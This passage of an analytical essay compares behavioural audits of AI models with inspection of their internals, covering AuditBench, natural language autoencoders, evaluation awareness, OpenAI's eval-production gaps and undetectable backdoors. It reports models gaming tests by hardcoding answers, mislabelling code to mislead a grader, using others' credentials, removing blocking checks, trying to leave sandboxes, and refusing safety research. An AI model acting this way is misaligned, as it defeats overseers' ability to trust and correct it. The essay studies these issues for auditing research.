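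The comparison wasn't entirely fair to inspection either. The sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles all read activations from 50 generic prompts that the researchers had fixed in advance, whereas the agent could give the scaffolded tools hints about what to try. Activations from a generic prompt may reveal little about a fault that appears only when an Anthropic researcher asks for feedback. None of the white-box tools helped with that fault. Scaffolded user sampling found it in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, because the users that the model invented kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

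AuditBench also doesn't include a fault that appears only outside tests, like assistant C's. All 56 models showed their faults more strongly than the original Llama did in the researchers' own test scenarios, so a behavioural auditor always had something to find. The argument for inspecting a model's internals is strongest for faults that behavioural tests don't reveal.

### Evidence that an agent couldn't use

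The researchers had first screened the tools with a simpler check, which tested only whether a tool's output contained useful information about the fault. Tools that passed often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and offer three explanations for it.

Agents never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When they had prefilling, they often forced the target to begin with words it would probably have written anyway.

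Some tools also misdirected agents. A model steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct it hadn't committed, and agents wasted time investigating the false confession. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with no extra tool, and missed faults that ordinary conversation would have revealed.

The last problem was interpreting the tools' output. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature described as relating to input and output formats in competitive programming. This was close to the actual behaviour, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and never gave the model an impossible problem.

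A more capable agent would probably have done better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. In one case, a white-box tool already made a large difference. One of the models trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with plain chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It did so in 15 runs each with two of the scaffolded tools, so a behavioural audit could also detect the fault.

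### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) in May 2026. It produces a few short paragraphs of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a list of features to interpret.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one list of activations, $h$, and writes a description of it, $z$. The *reconstructor* tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* calls this a round trip, from activation to text and back. If the rebuilt activations resemble the originals, the description must have contained a good deal of information about them.

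Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output and the average covers many activations and the descriptions written for them. The reconstructor learns from the correct answer, since the original activations are available. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

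The researchers report quality as the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8, so a few hundred words captured most of the variation in these activations.

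The training objective has no term for readability or truth. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise many passages, and trained both halves of the NLA on these summaries before the reinforcement stage so that it would start with readable text. When they skipped this step in early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

Researchers can test a description by editing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model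 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but the description evidently reflected something that affected the next line.

### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool on the model whose odd habits exploit errors in reward models. This time they trained both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that left out the Oxford documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the audit. To succeed, it had to establish in its report that the model had learned its habits exploited these errors.

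The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that, without access to training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% of runs, while agents with only conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never did. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found that the NLA described the choice as an example of known reward-model biases.

The NLA helped the agents see what the odd habits had in common, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. That may explain part of the difference from AuditBench, where the task was to name a behaviour, and conversation is a good way to find behaviours. Here the agents had to find the reason for the behaviours, which is closer to what an ethical auditor wants to know about assistants A and B.

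At a 12% success rate, about seven audits in eight still missed a deliberately planted fault. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read, and an auditor wouldn't know which one to choose. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often named individual biases but didn't produce the terms for the underlying aim. The researchers had also found that their marking scheme gave too little credit to reports based on evidence from the model's internals, so they changed it to credit that evidence. The change is defensible, since those reports contained the right answer, but it favours the tool being tested.

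### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Anthropic also used NLAs to produce its published figures on how often its models internally recognise a test. The study of Claude Opus 4.6 used 16 evaluations, seven about safety and nine about ability. The researchers picked 50 random positions from each reply and had the NLA describe the activations there. A separate language model graded each description, and a reply counted as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentioned being in an evaluation. Two of the researchers marked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this grader 97% of the time.

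In ten of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the replies counted as aware. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of replies in only one evaluation, where it learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it the opportunity to blackmail him. In one run of that evaluation, Claude declined to do so and gave its reasons without mentioning a test, while the NLA described the activations with the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

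Small errors can add up when a reply counts as aware if any one of 50 descriptions is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of replies would count as aware by mistake. The researchers compared the evaluations with 50 real programming sessions. Two of the sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that ought to affect this belief, to see whether the NLA's readings followed. They did so in three ways:

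- They compared evaluations with real use. The readings were higher on the evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested. In all six evaluations where they tried both, the readings rose and fell accordingly.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the differences were within the margin of error.

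The steering check is the weakest of the three. Adding a direction for "this is a test" puts that information into the activations, so the check shows that an NLA can detect the information when it is present, not that the model already represented it. Rewriting the prompts is more informative because it changes only the model's input. Even so, a chemistry question with four lettered options looks like an exam, and a model may represent that fact without representing that it is being tested itself. The grader tried to separate the two by counting descriptions that mentioned a benchmark for language models but not those that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam.

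Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the readings move in the right direction. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, and in the blackmail evaluation the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed in its written output.

None of these figures shows that awareness of being tested changed what Claude did. The Decoder describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, edited a model's written reasoning. The model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested, and less often when they added such thoughts. An auditor who finds unspoken suspicion in a model therefore has a reason to doubt its good results, but would have to remove the suspicion and run the test again to establish that it produced them.

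### How a fluent description can be wrong

NLAs make many false statements, including about the text the model had been reading, where the researchers could check them. For a passage on Korean dynastic history, for example, the NLA named a historical source that the passage didn't contain. The Decoder reports accuracy of about 64% for general themes and 24% for specific details such as quotations and numbers. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes.

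Part of the reason may be that training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that aid reconstruction, and false claims can do that too. A person describing a photograph over the telephone might say "he looks like Napoleon" because it helps the listener draw the hat and the pose, even though Napoleon isn't in the photograph. When the researchers deleted individual claims from the descriptions, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction most, followed by a false but relevant claim, then an irrelevant one. This suggests that training favours truth to some extent, but the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

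The verbaliser might also have learned a private code, in which the wording carried information that a human reader couldn't see. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

A harder problem is that the verbaliser is a capable language model and can draw its own conclusions, which a probe, as a simple formula, can hardly do. An NLA could receive activations that represent "phone", "guarantee" and "water", infer that a customer is about to be misled, and write this down even though the model it was examining had made no such inference. The summaries used at the start of training may encourage this, because the researchers had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model would be thinking about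 as it read each passage.

The same doubt applies to the success with the hidden objective. The NLA began as a copy of the planted model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. Its statement that chocolate was a known reward-model bias may have come from the activations or from those weights. The source matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know what the planted model was computing when it answered, but not to one who only wants to find the fault.

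Checks on the Korean history don't show how far to trust statements about the model's suspicions or intentions, because nobody has an independent record of those. An NLA may also miss a fault that can't be put into words. The researchers mention hidden triggers that mechanistic tools can detect but the model may be unable to describe.

Even a correct description, like an accurate probe, shows only that the information is present. An auditor would still need to intervene to tell assistant A from assistant B, for example by editing the description and checking whether the refusal goes away.

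### What internal evidence added before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several findings.

| Observed behaviour | What the NLA suggested | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian | it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker from the start | faulty training data: translated questions paired with untranslated answers |
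| Opus 4.6 reported a sum as 491 when its calculator returned 492 | it had already worked out 491 and relied on that | a separate method that traces which features affect an answer |
| Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and labelled its code as free of macros | the label was meant to mislead a grader | a related toy experiment on Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.6 passed evaluations without mentioning a test | it often recognised them | comparison with real use, steering and more realistic prompts |

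In the first three rows, the behaviour was visible from outside. Anyone who read the code from Mythos Preview could have seen that the label was false. The NLA supplied a possible reason for the behaviour, and the auditors then looked for other evidence of it. In the Russian case, this led them to a cause they could fix, which further conversations with the model might never have revealed.

The Decoder calls the false label a deliberate attempt at deception, but the evidence for this case is weaker. The evidence of intent comes from NLA descriptions, and the related experiment used another model in an artificial setting. In that experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even one. Editing the NLA description to say that even numbers brought a penalty produced more odd answers than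 steering in a random direction did. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The computation required also limits what such an audit can cover. An NLA writes about 500 tokens (pieces of words) for each activation it describes, so describing every word is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. AI agents' transcripts are often longer than this, so an auditor has to choose which parts to read.

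### OpenAI's reliance on behaviour

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes how the company checks a model's conduct through fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for failures. These methods mostly examine what models do, including what they write in their reasoning.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports serious misconduct in the adversarial audits: models used other people's credentials to finish tasks, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave a closed environment to recover lost data, and invented records without telling the user. OpenAI cautions, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, that such results depend on the auditors' access and resources and don't show how often the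 misconduct occurs in real use.

OpenAI also found that its newer models recognise tests more easily than earlier ones did. It discusses this alongside *metagaming*, which it defines as reasoning about how the model is graded or overseen, beyond anything in the scenario itself. In OpenAI's data, models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better in tests than in real use, as assistant C does.

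The finding comes from Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They tested whether six models, acting as agents, respect warnings they meet during a task, and compared the results with similar real-world decisions in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, which also reports the following figures.

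| | In the test | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

| What the model thought the test was measuring | Warnings respected |
|---|---|
| whether it respects warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| whether it resists malicious instructions (incorrect) | 22.8% |

The models that made the second guess may have mistaken the warning for a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker hides in something an agent reads. A well-trained agent ignores such instructions, so an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for one fails the test by applying a generally sound precaution.

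Hsu and Arnesen tested this experimentally. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose shifted their scores substantially in one direction, and telling them an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The guess about the purpose therefore mattered in this test, but it is less clear how much of the gap it explains, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones and the study covered only six models.

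Hsu and Arnesen could work out the reason for a failure from behaviour alone, without access to activations, because these models usually wrote their suspicions down. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever did so in most of its evaluations, and a method that relies on written reasoning would have found almost nothing there. The method an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how much a model writes about its own circumstances, which can change from one version to the next.

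Records of real use avoid the problem of recognisable tests, and OpenAI tries to obtain similar evidence before release by replaying past conversations with a new model. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that OpenAI replays about 1.3 million conversations, that the predicted rate of a behaviour is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and that the method can't detect anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, an assistant handling a million messages a day could misbehave five times a day. Models can also sometimes recognise the replay when the simulated tool results are inconsistent.

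### How many real faults would an audit find?

In July 2026 Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised pre-release assessments, arguing that their detection rate is poorly established. The detection rate is the share of models with a given serious fault in which the assessment would find it. Without some idea of this rate, readers can't tell how reassured to be when a developer reports that an assessment found nothing.

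The planted-fault tests support her view. They measure detection rates most directly, and their results vary widely. Across all the tools in AuditBench, the agents found 51.3% of the faults in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. The groups had the same 14 faults and differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group most resembles future frontier models.

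It is unclear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than real ones. They may be easier because narrow fine-tuning leaves concentrated traces in a network, while a fault that develops gradually over long training may be more spread out. But the researchers had also trained their models specifically not to confess, which could make the faults harder to find and which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do.

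OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. One case can't establish how often pre-release evaluations miss such failures.

Outside assessments have the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues report no confirmed sabotage. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety research, so the result is limited evidence of how they would behave if they did take part. In *Investigating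 models for misalignment*, the institute calls evaluations for misalignment "still nascent".

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations work with its internal resources. One of them, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This addresses Pan's complaint more directly than another round of tests on the models would. The interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, focusing on training runs. Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It has promised to publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors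 but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

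## Objections to relying on inspection, and the replies

Better tools would probably find more planted faults, but they wouldn't remove a more basic worry about inspection. Two inspectors could apply the same tools correctly to the same network and reach different explanations of what it does.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in more than one way. A network might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

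Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that inspectors use on larger models. In one, the inspector finds a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives all the right answers by itself, and works out which logical step each neuron performs. In the other, the inspector starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, the inspector changes an intermediate result in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. The researchers counted only explanations that passed perfectly.

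| Strategy | Explanations of the XOR network with a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all |
| Algorithm first, with two candidate algorithms | 159 ways to place an algorithm in the network, including some for each candidate |

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the other strategy. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

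These counts overstate the problem for an auditor. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference an ethical audit could often ignore. They also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, although the decrease was no longer significant beyond four functions. A language model learns very many tasks, so it may leave less room for rival explanations, but nobody has shown this. They accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scale should explain why. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

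Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that if the inspector may use any mapping between an algorithm and a network, almost any algorithm will match. Assistant B, from the phone shop, is a simple example of how this can happen. One of its two activations is 1 if the customer would be misled, the other is 1 if the request uses the familiar wording, and B refuses whenever the second is 1. An inspector could still describe B as an algorithm that checks whether the customer would be misled ($M$) and whether the two activations differ ($D$), then refuses if $M$ and $D$ differ.

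| Request | Activations | $M$ | $D$ | The algorithm | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee excludes water damage, original words | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | refuses | refuses |
| Guarantee excludes it, new words | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | helps | helps |
| Guarantee covers it, original words | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | refuses | refuses |
| Guarantee covers it, new words | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | helps | helps |

The algorithm matches B on every request and also passes the causal test. If the inspector takes the original request and changes $M$ from 1 to 0 while holding $D$ at 0, the algorithm helps. Keeping $D$ at 0 requires the two activations to stay equal, so the corresponding change in the network turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and B helps too. This change also erases the familiar wording, but the inspector would report that B had refused because the customer would be misled.

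Inspectors can avoid this mistake by requiring every step of the algorithm to correspond to a direction in the activations, with a threshold $t$. This rules out $D$, which would need a direction that scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) above $t$, and (0, 0) at or below it. Since (0, 0) scores 0, $t \ge 0$. The score of (1, 1) is the sum of the scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is above $2t$ and therefore above $t$, when it should be below. (The same argument works with the signs reversed.) However, some concepts may not correspond to directions, and an inspector who insists on directions would then reject the true explanation.

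Testing new predictions helps catch a different error. A flexible mapping can fit the recorded requests closely and fail on others, so the inspector should hold the mapping fixed, predict how a change will affect requests about other products, and only then make the change. This wouldn't expose the contrived account of B, whose predictions would keep coming true, so inspectors need both safeguards. Méloux and colleagues also suggest demanding a causal reason for whatever an explanation leaves out. The inspector should show both that a circuit works alone and that altering the rest of the network makes no difference.

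How much of the objection remains depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor who wants to predict a model's conduct can accept several explanations that predict it equally well, much as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities. But an auditor who wants to know the reason for a refusal needs all the surviving explanations to agree on that reason. I don't see how this favours behavioural audits, though, because an explanation that passes the inspector's tests must also match the network's answers, so an auditor who has only the answers is left with at least as many explanations.

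### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden response to a secret change in the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a system for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then, for a fee, tell applicants how to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

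Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training, with outputs $-1$ and $1$, and let $\tilde h$ be one from a dishonest trainer who keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ such that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable to someone with white-box access if, for every test $T$ that runs in a feasible time,

$$\big|\Pr[T(h) = 1] - \Pr[T(\tilde h) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

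where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. The test receives the complete description of the classifier, including its weights. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist for two classes of model. The first is classifiers trained with the Random Fourier Features method, where the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who also has the training data. The second is random networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, as proofs in cryptography usually do.

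Neither class includes language models, and the researchers leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same thing. The theorem also concerns sabotage, in which somebody plants a backdoor and keeps the key, whereas assistant C misleads ordinary customers without any secret signal. The proof gives no reason to think that a fault acquired by accident would be as well hidden.

The same paper's other main result is worse for behavioural audits than for inspection, and it applies to *any* classifier. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor so that someone who can only query the classifier cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered version and the original differ. For models in general, then, the paper proves a limit only on black-box access, and white-box access might still reveal the tampering.

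Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't require anyone to find the backdoor. A client could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, and of where its random numbers came from. That works when the client is buying only computing power, but is much harder when the client relies on the trainer's expertise. Further training by the client may not help, because the backdoors that work in any classifier can be made to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor if the client knows roughly how large the secret changes that trigger it are. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a later paper by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them.

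Even without sabotage, training can weaken internal detectors, since a model may keep its behaviour while the activations that a detector reads change.

The objection therefore succeeds when an auditor has reason to distrust the developer, because the auditor can't certify that a model contains no deliberate backdoor just by examining the finished weights. The theorem is only a weak objection to inspecting a model for faults that an honest developer introduced by accident.

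### Complete understanding and single claims

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

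His main argument is that a system's conduct can hide deception. He compares testing for it from outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which has some use but is plainly unreliable. He also thinks that inspection could turn a stalled debate into an empirical one. Some people find the theoretical arguments for expecting deceptive AI convincing and others find them laughable, and catching a model during a deceitful computation would give both sides evidence to examine.

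Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by identifying its parts and how they work together, is the wrong way to study a complex system. They compare it to weather forecasting, which meteorologists don't do by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion.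 They argue that if this were possible, nobody would have needed such a large model.

They add that compression discards unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious point for an auditor, because "It refuses to mislead customers" might summarise almost everything assistant C does in tests and omit the one condition in which it does mislead them.

Their other evidence is the field's record:

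- Researchers produced *saliency maps* to show which parts of an image had influenced a network. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when some of the network's layers were set to random values.
- In 2021 researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern. On a different set of sentences, it responded to something else.
- Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one ability in a model with 70 billion weights. The neurons they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
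- DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from internal inspection have been "roughly nonexistent". That judgement was harsh in 2025 and is harder to defend now that natural language autoencoders have helped Anthropic trace a model's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data. But AuditBench gives their scepticism some support, because no internal tool it tested beat the best behavioural tools overall.

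Hendrycks and Hiscott accept some forms of inspection, and their argument is mainly about the level at which inspectors should work. They recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. The moral directions that Yu and colleagues found and the race and sex directions that Karvonen and Marks removed are patterns of this kind.

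The laboratories have since moved some way towards the critics' position. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction.

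One of Lindsey's reasons for internal inspection is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that investigators need to understand real misconduct, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. They often can't tell from a model's conduct alone what led it to act.

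Lindsey attributes the change to the urgency of present problems, so the update isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible. Still, an auditor can't plan on having a complete account of a frontier model any time soon.

Many audits don't need a full account of the network. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant's refusals depend on the fact that the customer would be misled. The auditor finds a direction for that fact, predicts for each of 60 new requests whether removing it will undo the refusal, and removes a random direction of the same size as a check. If all 60 predictions come true and the random changes do nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that such predictions fail less than 5% of the time, because $0.95^{60}$ is just under 0.05. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't need a full account of Claude Opus 4.6 to collect evidence that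 it recognised tests without mentioning them.

This reply works for claims that something is present and affects the answer, but not for claims that something is absent. To establish that nothing in the assistant ever overrides its concern for the customer, the auditor would have to rule out every other mechanism, and the 60 requests might all lack the condition that triggers one. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about unusual cases applies to such claims, and single claims about the internals can't replace the complete understanding that Amodei hoped for.

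### Surgeons and track records

Some critics think that even a perfect explanation of how a model works would not settle whether a particular use of it is acceptable. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence about a model's internals is useful, but they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive condition for letting anyone use the model.

One objection is that understanding an AI system's internals is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether to rely on it. People can do without that understanding when they can check the outputs independently, as a proof assistant checks each step of a mathematical proof. Understanding is also not enough if nobody monitors the system, answers for its mistakes or can withdraw it. For example, a hospital could understand a diagnostic model completely and still give patients no way to challenge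 its diagnoses.

Konrad and colleagues mainly compare AI systems with human experts. They write, "Authorizing a surgeon to practice does not require a theory of her cognition." Institutions rely instead on training, examinations, supervised practice, monitoring and liability, and can take away her licence. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for each use of an AI system, and propose a measure called Verification Coverage to report which are in place.

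Another objection is that information inside a model may not affect its behaviour. In a clinical study, Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect information about hazards in a model's activations and how well its outputs reflected that information. This gives auditors another reason to intervene on the model instead of only reading its activations.

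One reply to the comparison with surgeons uses the critics' own evidence. An examination tests only a small part of what a surgeon does, but it works because human abilities tend to go together. We expect someone who can perform a difficult operation to be able to count the instruments afterwards. Konrad and colleagues report that AI abilities are much less even. Some models recognise letters but can't reliably count them. In a field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution. Konrad and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own authorisation. But even within a single use, this unevenness means that a good record on one set of cases supports fewer conclusions about a model than about a person.

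A surgeon also remains the same person from year to year, while a developer may replace a model within months. OpenAI warns that new models may easily identify a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation, so a method that gave trustworthy results for the old model may not do so for the new one. Records do carry over to some extent. In OpenAI's study of how models respond to warnings, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

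Monitoring after release is also limited, because the institutions that Konrad and colleagues rely on work best for harms that somebody notices. Hospitals can count deaths after surgery, but a customer who believes a lie about her phone's guarantee has no reason to complain until the phone gets wet, and perhaps not even then. Those institutions are also often missing. One review that Konrad and colleagues cite found that only 9.0% of the documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a forward-looking study of the device's performance after release.

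The objectors are still right to oppose a rule that nobody may use a model until inspectors can explain it. Such a rule would block many uses whose results people can easily check, and would allow others that nobody supervises. The European Union's AI Act doesn't impose one, and relies instead on duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring. However, the comparison with surgeons doesn't show that auditors can do without inspection, particularly when a failure would be hard to notice or too serious to wait for.

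### What a feature for harm leaves open

Suppose all these difficulties were solved, and an inspector could prove that an assistant has an internal representation of harm to the customer and that this representation affects its answers. The inspector would still not know whether the assistant gives harm the right importance.

An assistant might estimate the harm to a customer, $k$, and the value of the sale, $s$, both in pounds, and refuse to write a misleading message when $wk > s$, where $w$ is the weight it gives to harm. For a sale worth £100, an inspector could raise the internal estimate of harm step by step until the assistant refuses. If that happens at £50, then $w = 2$. The inspector has learned how the assistant trades a customer's loss against the shop's gain, but cannot determine by measurement whether 2 is too low, or whether an honest assistant should make this trade at all.

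Complete transparency doesn't settle whether a system's ethical priorities are right. The robot controller that Dennis and colleagues verified is fully transparent. It adds up the severity scores for the humans, so it would let one person fall into a hole (scored 10) to spare three others a collision (4 each). The people who chose the scores still have to judge whether three collisions are worse than one fall.

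The name of a feature can hide the same kind of choice. An inspector who labels a feature "harm" applies that word to all the texts that activate it, which might describe insults, financial losses and injuries to animals. Two people could agree on which texts activate the feature but disagree about whether the label is right, because they have different views of what counts as harm.

Behavioural auditors face this problem too. They can record that an assistant refused, but they need a moral judgement to say whether the refusal was right or wrong. So the objection gives no reason to prefer either method. It applies to anyone who hopes a technical result could replace that judgement.

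Inspection can still make the moral disagreement more precise. Karvonen and Marks's experiment, for example, is good evidence that race and sex influenced the models' hiring decisions, which most people think they shouldn't. Someone who supports preferences for disadvantaged groups could accept the same evidence and defend the models' choices, but the two sides would at least be arguing about the same fact.

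## What an inspection-based audit would need

Suppose an auditor has white-box access to the phone shop's assistant and wants to test whether it refuses to write a misleading message *because* the customer would be misled. Much of the work comes before the auditor reads any activations. The auditor has to list what else could explain the refusals and work out what each explanation implies that the others don't.

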